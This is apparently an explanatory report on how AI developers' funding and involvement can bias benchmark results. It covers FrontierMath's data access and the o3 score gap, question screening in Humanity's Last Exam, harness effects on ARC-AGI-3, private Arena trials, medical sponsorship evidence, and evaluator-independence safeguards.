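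Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said the institute could not vouch for it before testing the model on held-out problems, which it was still preparing in January 2025. Besiroglu had mentioned the held-out set as a safeguard without making clear that it was unfinished, so his reply was more reassuring than it should have been.

Later OpenAI models did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could not see. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had (18%) and 10 of the 20 held-out ones (50%). GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Contamination would normally produce the opposite pattern. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, by 52% to 42%, but Epoch AI found that neither this difference nor the model's Tier 4 difference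 was statistically significant.

The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier, which would explain why both models did better on them and could hide a small benefit from contamination. Epoch AI could check this by comparing how Anthropic's and Google's models score on the two groups of problems, since neither company has seen either group. The existing results also come from models released long after o3, so they cannot settle what OpenAI did in 2024.

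### Why o3 scored 25% and then about 10%

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own test results on April 18. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reported a score of around 10%. The difference from OpenAI's first score has at least three innocent explanations, though many readers took it as a sign that the first score had been false.

OpenAI had changed the model before releasing it. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general. A faster model that reasons for less time may well be worse at very hard mathematics. Outsiders also could not repeat the December test, because customers never received the version used in it.

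The computing budget was probably different too. When OpenAI's Mark Chen announced the result, he said the company had passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", which means letting the model do much more work on each problem. One way to do this is to run many attempts and submit the most common answer. Suppose a model solves a quarter of the problems 40% of the time and never solves the rest. With one attempt at each problem, it would score 10% on average. With 50 attempts, about 20 would give the correct answer to each solvable problem. If the wrong answers were all different, the correct answer would be the most common one for each of those problems, and the model would score 25%. A larger budget could therefore produce a gap of this size without any change to the model.

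Epoch AI's other tests confirm that repeated attempts and tools affect scores. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs on Tier 4, and eight different problems in total. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports that GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved.

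The third explanation is that the problems changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch's own test used 290. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set included the original 180 and the model failed all 110 new ones, it would still have scored about 16%. The new problems therefore cannot explain the whole drop to 10%, and the model or its computing budget must also have made a difference.

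BusinessGhana points out that OpenAI's own December chart included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's later result. This suggests that the December version also scored about 10% when given less compute, so the difference in compute may explain most of the gap. OpenAI therefore did not hide the lower score, although Chen's remarks drew attention to the higher one.

Contamination would not explain well the gap between OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10%. OpenAI had most of the solutions when Epoch AI tested the released model, so a model that had memorised them should have scored far more than 10%. The December version could have memorised them, but OpenAI would then have had to remove the answers before release. The complaint that nobody could check the 25% is still fair, because OpenAI ran the test itself on an unreleased model, with a computing budget that customers did not get.

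### What Epoch AI changed

In June 2025, Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, tell all contributors who was paying, and name its funders when it published. It also promised to give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the problems or by charging any company the same way for controlled access.

The existing contract still applied after these promises, and OpenAI remained the only developer with access to FrontierMath, including Tier 4, which it had also commissioned. But its access to Tier 4 was more limited, because it could not see the questions or solutions for the 20 held-out problems, whereas it had every question in Tiers 1–3.

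Epoch AI now discloses much more than it did in its one-sentence acknowledgement in 2024. Its report on GPT-5.4 includes OpenAI's funding, the number of problems OpenAI could see, and separate results for the problems it could and couldn't see. Readers can therefore look for signs of contamination themselves.

Other developers can have their systems tested but cannot see the private problems. Epoch AI's list of funders includes a 2026 project for Google DeepMind to evaluate its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. Google DeepMind could learn its score from such a test, but OpenAI can also study the questions its models get wrong, which is much more helpful for improving them.

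Epoch AI has also received other funding for FrontierMath. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) describes a $70,000 grant, partly for a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians do on some of the problems. But OpenAI has continued to pay for work on the benchmark, including a data audit in 2026.

### The corrected edition

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that a review using AI had found fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. It released a corrected edition on June 12, after people had checked the findings. In Tiers 1–3, it corrected 123 problems and removed five. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

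These errors had gone uncorrected for a long time partly because the problems were private, so hardly anyone outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could check them the way OpenZeppelin had checked EVMbench.

OpenAI paid for the audit, which created an obvious conflict of interest because its own models were on the leaderboard. The published results do not suggest that OpenAI benefited unfairly. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose for all models and the rankings stayed broadly similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the new edition, although Epoch AI was still adding results around that time.

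The rise in scores is also weak evidence against memorisation. A model that had memorised the old answers would have lost points wherever Epoch AI replaced a wrong answer with the right one. This argument does not apply to problems where Epoch AI changed the question, and the announcements do not give the number of corrections of each kind.

Scores on the old and corrected versions of Tier 4 are hard to compare. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old version, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on the corrected one, as QbitAI reported. Astra is clearly much better at mathematics, but part of the 60-point difference comes from corrections to the test.

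OpenAI's access to the problems cannot explain Astra's high score. Two of the 43 remaining Tier 4 problems are public, so 97.6% means that Astra solved 40 of the other 41. Before the correction, OpenAI could not see 20 of the Tier 4 problems. Even if all seven problems that Epoch AI removed were among those 20, Astra must have solved at least 12 of the remaining 13. Unless OpenAI has since gained access to more problems, Astra solved research-level questions that its developer had never seen.

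### Problems without known answers

Epoch AI has moved on to problems that were unsolved when it selected them, so no developer could have a secret list of solutions. This set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, began with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a charitable funder, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. A program checks each proposed answer. OpenAI paid for work on this verification in 2026, so it has helped fund the process that decides whether its own models pass. In July, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs might have rejected correct solutions.

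FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI launched on September 1, 2026, is more open. It contains 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest from the 652 that were still unsolved. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Google DeepMind maintains the public library that supplied 50 of the 68 Lean statements, so a second AI developer contributed material, but everyone can inspect it.

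A Lean proof is reliable evidence but can be extremely laborious to write. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an 18-page proof, produced by an OpenAI model, that took 1.2 million lines to express in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked an earlier result. A model could therefore find the right argument and still fail the test.

Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

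Epoch AI had early access to Astra, before OpenAI had published its prices, so it applied the spending limit using the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that Astra's unsuccessful attempts had cost $545 to $572 each. Astra had also solved a third problem for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that solution from the score. This correction was fair and went against OpenAI, but it was imperfect because Astra had planned its work around a budget that looked larger than it was, and might have done better or worse if given the true limit.

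Epoch AI also gave Astra many extra attempts with larger budgets, and Astra eventually solved five of the 68 problems. All the attempts together used more than $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Epoch AI was right to leave these results out of the score, because it reported no such effort for the other companies' models. For the same reason, it would be unfair to compare Astra's five solved problems with Claude's zero.

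Neither the announcement nor the paper names a funder for the Erdős set, and Epoch AI's list of funders does not include one. Epoch AI has promised to disclose industry sponsorship, which suggests that it used its general funds. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave it $600,000 for computing in July 2026, more than enough to cover these runs, but Epoch AI does not say that the grant paid for them. It is also unclear whether OpenAI charged for use of its unreleased model.

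The table compares access to the three sets. The figures for Tiers 1–4 predate the June 2026 correction and exclude the twelve public samples.

| Set | Who paid | Questions OpenAI can see | Solutions OpenAI can see | Questions other developers can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | OpenAI | All 290 | 237 | None |
| Tier 4 | OpenAI | 28 of 48 | 28 | None |
| FrontierMath Erdős | No funder named | All 68 | None known in August 2026 | All 68 |

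By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 open problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) credits many of these solutions to OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Future models may learn these proofs in training. Epoch AI can account for this by excluding any problem solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the remaining problems.

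That method works only if Epoch AI knows when somebody first solved a problem. A developer could solve one privately and train its next model on the unpublished proof. The model would then reproduce the proof in Epoch AI's test and appear to have discovered it. There is no sign that any company has done this. Publishing the questions gives every developer equal access to them, but a developer with a powerful unreleased model can still be the first to have the answers.

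## How a developer's part in a test can bias the result

Most of the argument about FrontierMath was about whether OpenAI might have trained on problems no other company could see. A developer can also affect a result by helping to choose what the test measures, supplying models to screen the questions, influencing the harness, trying many versions in private, or being a customer the evaluator hopes to keep. Any of these can cause bias, an error that pushes scores in a consistent direction. Adding questions and attempts reduces chance errors but doesn't remove bias.

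### Choosing what to measure

A developer can bias a benchmark's result by influencing the mix of tasks, even if every task is sound and every grade is correct. Suppose model A completes 90% of the bicycle shop's timetabling tasks and 60% of its tasks about writing to customers, while model B completes 70% and 80%. If the benchmark has equal numbers of each, both models score 75%. If 70% of the tasks are timetabling, A scores 81% and B scores 73%. To gain this advantage, A's developer only has to convince the evaluator that timetabling matters more. It may sincerely believe this, since companies tend to build what they think is important.

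Dave and colleagues built a simulated market that works the same way. A model's expected score is the sum of six abilities, each multiplied by the weight the benchmark gives it. The simulated benchmarks gave reasoning and coding more weight than customers' needs justified, so companies that followed the scores invested in the wrong mix of abilities. But the researchers set the customers' needs by hand, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how large the effect is.

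No study appears to have measured how much a developer's influence over the choice of tasks changes scores. There is some evidence from medicine about a similar decision, the choice of what to compare a product with. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that pharmaceutical companies tend to test their drugs against weaker competitors. An AI developer does much the same if it leaves the best rival model out of the table of results it publishes at launch.

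Developers sometimes help make tests that their rivals win, as OpenAI did with PaperBench. Readers can check for this bias if the evaluator publishes scores for each type of task. In the bicycle example, A's lead disappears when the two types count equally. A lead that holds under every reasonable weighting cannot be due to the weights, but the evaluator may still have left out a type of task.

### Training on the questions or their close relatives

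A developer that has the questions can train on them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence of contamination across widely used tests. Language models drafted this RAND report, and researchers checked it. But a developer can gain an advantage without intending to. Its engineers may notice which kinds of questions the model gets wrong and buy more practice material of that kind. Test questions may also end up in the company's records of conversations, from which another team later selects training data.

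An experiment with data from Chatbot Arena shows how much a model can gain from training on questions similar to a test's. On this public leaderboard, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A developer that connects its model to the site through its own servers receives every prompt sent to that model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on the same amount of material but varied the share that came from the Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts similar to the Arena's. The version trained with no Arena material won 23.5% of its comparisons, and the version trained with 70% Arena material won 49.9%. Other abilities improved little, so most of the gain was specific to this kind of test.

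*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The number of prompts is not a serious problem, because a gain of 26 percentage points on 500 prompts is far too large to be due to chance. The objection to the AI judge is stronger. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores correlate at 98.6% with Arena scores, but that correlation could weaken once a developer starts training for one of the two tests.

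Some developers receive much more Arena data than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. It is not known how much of this data OpenAI or Google used in training.

The best evidence against this bias in a particular case is that the model scores equally well on comparable questions held out from the developer. OpenAI's later models passed a version of this check on FrontierMath, although the held-out problems and the others may not have been equally hard.

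### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Evaluators often make a test harder by trying each proposed question on existing models and discarding those the models answer correctly. This is a sensible way to avoid early saturation, but it treats the models used for screening differently from the others.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 questions, and models A and B can each answer 400 of them, including 300 that both can answer. If the evaluator discards the questions A can answer, 600 remain, of which B can answer 100. A then scores 0% and B scores 17%, although both would have scored 40% on the full set.

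*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes large-scale screening of test questions. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts and offered $500,000 in prizes. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. Exact-answer questions went forward only if the models failed them, and multiple-choice questions only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human reviewers, and the public test has 2,500.

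The first scores were very low, with GPT-4o at 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 at 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this was "partially by design". Models used in screening can still score above zero because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a model answers a question correctly one time in five, the question has an 80% chance of getting past that model, which may then answer it correctly in the real test. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against treating small improvements near zero as progress.

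The best evidence on rankings comes from an older paper, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). Phang, Chen and colleagues used 18 language models in turn to filter four existing tests, then ran all the models on the remaining questions. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model was used to filter it. The models' ranking depended on which one had done the filtering, and a model did especially badly on questions that a version of itself had filtered.

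Those models were far smaller than today's, and the filtering was automatic. Humanity's Last Exam is closer to tests in which people write questions to defeat a model. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same disadvantage in two tests of that kind, but two were too few for a firm conclusion. Screening with several models, as Humanity's Last Exam did, should also spread the disadvantage among them.

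Filtering also favours bad questions. Phang and colleagues found that it disproportionately kept items whose correct answers human annotators had disagreed about. A question with a wrong listed answer is particularly likely to survive, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempted submissions to Humanity's Last Exam had listed wrong answers, and all of those had passed the screening, they would have made up 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The errors FutureHouse later reported in the chemistry and biology answers suggest that the reviewers missed many wrong answers.

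A developer that supplies the screening model may lower its own score, because the evaluator rejects questions that model answers correctly. But the developer can also benefit, because its old model will start near zero and the next one will appear to have improved greatly. If the evaluator screens only with competitors' models, the developer benefits immediately. An evaluator could measure the effect of screening by keeping a random sample of the rejected questions and comparing the models' rankings with and without them.

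### A harness that suits one model

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games made by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores came from different harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserved the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and summarized older parts of a long game.

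The two headline scores also came from different reasoning settings, so the table compares the harnesses at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Astra's reasoning setting hardly affected its score with this harness, but changed it by as much as 45 points with the Standard harness.

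Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. The fair comparison uses Astra's score on the Standard harness, which was 62.7%. That is still far above Sol's 7.8%, so TNW's headline gives the harness too much credit. In July, OpenAI tried the same two features with Sol on the public games, and Sol reached only 38.3%.

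OpenAI had run that July experiment to argue that the benchmark's common harness was unfair. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them with that setting on. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

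This is a good argument that identical conditions can put some models at a disadvantage. But OpenAI then recommended that people comparing models rely on tests with its preferred settings, which suits OpenAI. A customer who plans to use Astra through OpenAI's own software will learn more from the adapter score. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, because every model has the same tools.

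ARC Prize now reports both and labels them on its leaderboard. To find out whether the adapter favours OpenAI, it would need to test other companies' models with equally well-made adapters. If they gained as much as Astra, the ranking would not change. A developer that helps build a benchmark's only harness is more likely to cause lasting bias, because its competitors may never get to try their own.

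### Publishing the best of many private trials

A developer can test ten versions of a model and publish only the highest score. That score will be genuine but probably too high.

Suppose all ten versions deserve a score of 1,200, and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points, so that about two thirds of measurements fall within 10 points of the true value. The expected highest score is

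expected best = true score + (standard error × *m*),

where *m* is the average highest value among that many random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws, *m* is about 1.54, so the best version should score about 1,215 even though it is no better than the others. The excess would be about 6 points with two versions, 20 with 27 and 22 with 50. Getting four times as many votes for each version would halve the standard error, and so halve the excess.

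On Chatbot Arena's scale, a model with a 15-point lead wins only about 52% of the votes against the lower-rated model. Customers would barely notice the difference in quality, but a 15-point gain could move a model past several competitors on a crowded leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues tested this in March 2025 by entering two identical copies of a model under different names, without telling the organisers. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way (a standard error of about 10). LMArena replied that the margins overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that publishes the luckier result benefits from this noise.

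Singh and colleagues also found 27 private models from Meta and ten from Google on the Arena shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They found none from academic laboratories, and concluded that only favoured companies knew they could test models privately. LMArena denied favouritism. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, so both sides had an interest in the dispute.

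They disagreed most about the size of the effect. The paper gives two simulated results, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and one of about 50 points from testing 20. These results cannot describe the same conditions, since testing more versions should increase the gain. LMArena estimated a gain of only 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which matches the formula above if the standard error is about 5 points.

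Much of the gap comes from what each side counted as bias. In the paper's simulation, some versions were truly better than others. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, argues that part of a benchmark's job is to help a developer find its best version, and that only the lucky part of the score is bias. That distinction is valid but incomplete. Two different versions of a larger model that Singh and colleagues entered scored 1,097 and 1,059, a difference probably too large to be chance alone. If customers receive the better version, the developer has done nothing wrong by choosing it. But a version can be better mainly at pleasing Arena voters, and a competitor that entered only one version could not make that choice.

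LMArena also argued that the effect of luck on a score shrinks as visitors keep voting after the release. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. The ten versions in the example above would not trigger the label. Even when the label applied, a score that combined 3,000 lucky votes from before the release with 2,000 new ones would keep 60% of the excess when the label came off. By then, launch-day news stories would already have reported the higher score.

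Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that LMArena's first public replies did not address the incentive to enter dozens of versions and reveal only the best one. LMArena could settle much of the argument by publishing how the scores of heavily tested models changed after release, because the bias was small if those scores did not fall.

The same arithmetic applies to any benchmark a developer can run privately, and it matters more when scores vary widely. With the $1,500 standard deviation assumed earlier for Vending-Bench, a five-run average has a standard error of about $670, and the best of ten such averages would be about $1,000 too high.

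### Hoping for the next contract

An evaluator that wants more work from a developer can report every number correctly and still describe the results too kindly. It might mention a serious failure only deep in its report, or write that a model "showed no clear ability" when the test was too short to tell. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers largely control how evaluators' results are interpreted. They also report complaints of very short deadlines. Short deadlines can weaken an evaluator's findings even when it isn't trying to please the developer.

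There is very little direct evidence that a developer's involvement biases the results of AI tests. Andon Labs' unflattering reports on Anthropic's models suggest that evaluators do not always give in to developers, but one evaluator's record cannot establish how evaluators behave in general.

Medicine has much better evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

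A third figure is the most relevant to softened wording. Sponsored studies were 0.83 times as likely as independent ones (0.70 to 0.98) to draw conclusions that agreed with their own results. If 90 of every 100 independent studies did so, about 75 of every 100 sponsored studies would. However, this estimate comes from only six papers, and its upper limit is close to 1, which would mean no difference.

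The usual checks on a study's methods did not reveal the cause. Sponsored studies were no worse than others on most of these checks, and were better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). An AI evaluator could likewise have an excellent test harness and careful graders and still produce a biased report.

Oostrom compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs but had different sponsors, to account for the possibility that companies might sponsor better drugs. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac, a competitor's drug, in 12 of 14 trials that Wyeth paid for, but in only one of three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker was involved. Most of this difference came from unfavourable trials that were never published, and the effect was smaller after medical journals began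 requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

Oostrom's results suggest that hiding studies may do more harm than flattering write-ups, at least in psychiatry. The dispute about private trials on Chatbot Arena may also matter more than the 11 or 15 points involved would suggest, because a developer can hide unfavourable results on many benchmarks at once.

Other medical evidence is less clear. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and about 80% of those with mixed funding. But it covered only highly cited trials, and successful trials may attract more citations. In animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits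 in the studies without industry sponsorship. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies concluded in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, a difference that could be due to chance.

AI benchmarks resemble drug trials most in their incentives. In both fields, a company pays for evidence about a product it wants to sell and would prefer favorable results. AI evaluators may be under more pressure, because they have only a few large developers to work for and no established system for registering tests in advance. But rerunning a benchmark takes days, while repeating a drug trial takes years. It is also harder to tell which results are favorable in AI, since a high score on a hacking test may impress some customers but oblige the developer to delay a release.

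The medical figures give a reason to expect some bias in AI evaluations, but subtracting 27% or 34% from a benchmark score would not be a valid correction. A direct test, similar to Oostrom's, would have paid and unpaid evaluators run the same benchmark on the same models. Readers who did not know who had paid would then judge whether each report's conclusions matched its results.

### Honest mistakes and bad faith

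An honest developer and evaluator can still choose tasks that suit the developer's model, screen questions with an unrepresentative set of models, or build a harness around features they know well, without realising that another choice would have changed the ranking. A large company can also accidentally train its model on questions very similar to those in the benchmark. After months of working with the developer's staff, an evaluator may come to find their explanations convincing and soften a conclusion as a result.

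Private trials are harder to excuse. Releasing the best of ten versions is normal product development, and a marketing team may not know that this inflates the score, but the researchers who ran the trials probably do. If they don't report how many versions they tested, they are withholding information readers need, even if nobody asked for it.

Other acts clearly require bad faith, such as training on test questions after promising not to, entering identical copies of a model to publish the luckier score, leaving out a competitor because it won, or signing a conclusion that the evaluator does not believe. OpenAI's verbal agreement not to train on FrontierMath was meant to prevent one such act. A promise like that does not protect against a badly chosen harness or one-sided screening, which can bias the result even when the developer keeps its word.

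## Contracts, standards and laws meant to keep the evaluator independent

A contract can forbid a developer to train on the questions, and it can also specify who is told about the deal, what the evaluator's pay depends on, who approves its report and who may see the test. Several evaluators already work under such rules. Some American states have also begun to require independence by law, but these laws mainly concern safety audits and may well not cover a benchmark that a developer and an evaluator build together.

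### What the clauses prevent

If the partners disclose the funding before work begins, contributors can decide whether to take part, and readers can ask about access as soon as the first score appears. FrontierMath's mathematicians and readers did not get these chances, and Epoch AI has since changed its policy. SecureBio, which evaluates models' biological abilities and safeguards, discloses in every public report whether it received funding for the work. Stating that there was no funding is also useful, because readers then know that a report that doesn't mention funding is incomplete. However, readers who learn that a developer paid for a test have reason to suspect the score, but they can't calculate how much to correct it.

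A fixed fee removes the most obvious incentive to bias an evaluation, which is higher pay for a better result. SecureBio refuses any engagement in which funding depends on its findings. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators when they reach agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection or delivering the final assessment. They would also forbid extra pay for finding more failures, since it would give evaluators a reason to exaggerate them.

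An evaluator paid a fixed fee still has a financial reason to please the developer if it hopes for another contract. For example, an evaluator might earn $200,000 whatever it finds, and expect an 80% chance of a second contract of the same size after a favorable report but only a 50% chance after a harsh one. Honestly reporting bad results would then cost it $60,000 on average, even though its fee doesn't depend on what it finds. A three-year contract that the developer could not cancel over a bad report would postpone this pressure, but the pressure would return as the renewal date approached.

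The right to publish is probably the most valuable clause for outsiders, though its value depends on the details. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, which it then removes. Developers have no authority to remove unfavourable findings, and SecureBio states whether any removal materially affects its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that readers don't have only the developer's summary. This is SecureBio's own account of its conduct, but it is specific enough for a reader to notice if a report departs from it.

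Developers and evaluators can still disagree about what counts as confidential. A developer could claim that the number of attempts or the computing budget is a trade secret, but a score is hard to interpret without them. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a neutral arbitrator make the final decision in disputes over access, and that a panel of other evaluators handle disputes over findings. Under their proposal, companies could respond to a report and correct the faults it describes, but unresolved disagreements would stay visible in the record. Evaluators could also report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so a developer could not pass by withholding what the evaluator needed.

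A right to publish is weaker if the evaluator can decide afterwards which tests mattered. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record a plan before testing begins, naming the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need. The report would then separate the planned tests from anything the evaluator tried later. Like the registration of drug trials, this would help reduce selective reporting by either party, but it would not reveal tests that the developer ran alone and never mentioned.

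Giving rival developers equal access to the questions addresses the advantage that OpenAI had on FrontierMath, because each company can study the questions to find suitable settings for its own model. This makes comparisons between companies fairer. But if four companies have the questions, any of them could train on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes every company's score less trustworthy as a measure of ability on new problems.

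SecureBio does not share solutions or scoring information for its private tests with any developer, and it reports only overall statistics, so that a company cannot identify particular tasks and optimise for them. Its contracts forbid training on any part of its evaluations. Its tests also contain canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that make leaked copies easier to find. These precautions suit a test of dangerous biological knowledge, but they would make a benchmark less useful to a developer that joined the project to learn exactly where its model fails.

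Whoever owns the benchmark's questions can change these terms later. An evaluator that owns them can show them to critics, license them to rivals, correct them or retire them without asking its funder. If the developer owns them, the evaluator may need permission to do any of this. But owning the questions does not cover computing costs or oblige any company to let the evaluator test an unreleased model.

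Under a recusal rule, an employee of the evaluator who owns shares in a developer takes no part in assessing that developer's models, which removes a personal stake in the outcome. The evaluator may still depend on the developer for much of its income, and the recused employee may work closely with the colleagues doing the assessment. Recusal also does not address employees who own no shares but hope to be hired by the developer.

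### How large a held-out set needs to be

Of these safeguards, only a held-out set produces a number, and that number is unreliable when the set is small. Suppose a developer can see 250 of a benchmark's questions, and the evaluator hides another 50 along with their solutions. Epoch AI and OpenAI planned the same split for FrontierMath's first 300 problems, except that OpenAI would see the 50 questions without their solutions. The developer's model solves 60 of the visible questions, or 24%, and 7 of the hidden ones, or 14%.

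The usual test for a difference between two proportions is

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions, and *p* is the success rate on all the questions together. Here *p* is 67/300, or 22.3%. The bottom of the fraction comes to about 0.0645, so *z* is 0.10/0.0645, or about 1.55. The two-sided *p*-value is about 0.12. If the model were equally good at both groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in eight.

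At the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator would report no significant difference, even though the visible score may be 10 points too high, a large error when the true score is 14%. An evaluator who cares only about inflation could use a one-sided test, but its p-value of about 0.06 is still above the threshold.

The check was unlikely to succeed from the start. If the model's true success rates were 24% and 14%, an evaluator with 50 hidden questions would get a significant result about 30% of the time. With about 90 hidden questions, a 10-point gap would just reach the 5% significance threshold, but random variation would make the measured gap smaller than that about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the inflation would require roughly 230 hidden questions alongside the 250 visible ones.

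A benchmark of 300 questions cannot do this, however the partners divide it. An even split of 150 and 150 has only about a 60% chance of doing so. With 50 hidden questions, the evaluator can expect to catch only score inflation of about 16 points or more, which would be severe contamination. A finding of "no significant difference" from a small set therefore deserves little weight unless the report also states how large a gap the test could have detected.

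The evaluator should draw the hidden questions at random from the finished pool before the developer sees anything, because a hidden set that happens to be harder would make an honest developer look like it had cheated. Repeating each question many times reduces the noise from the model's varying answers, but it does not make 50 questions represent the subject better.

An evaluator can also reveal its hidden questions the first time it uses them, because if the model runs on the developer's servers, every question is sent there. The evaluator then needs either an agreement that the developer will not keep or read the records, or new questions for the next model. This protection matters more for SecureBio than for an evaluator that runs a single check, because SecureBio runs its hidden tasks regularly and compares the scores with its other tasks.

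Even a perfect held-out set would catch only contamination, because the hidden questions would share any slant in the choice of tasks.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, combined several of these safeguards in a standard called AEF-1, which it last updated in December 2025. The standard's full title describes it as minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. SecureBio helped write it and has adopted it, and METR also contributed, according to METR's *Careers*. Evaluators therefore wrote the standard for their own independence, which gave them an interest in rules they could meet, although much of AEF-1 consists of demands on developers.

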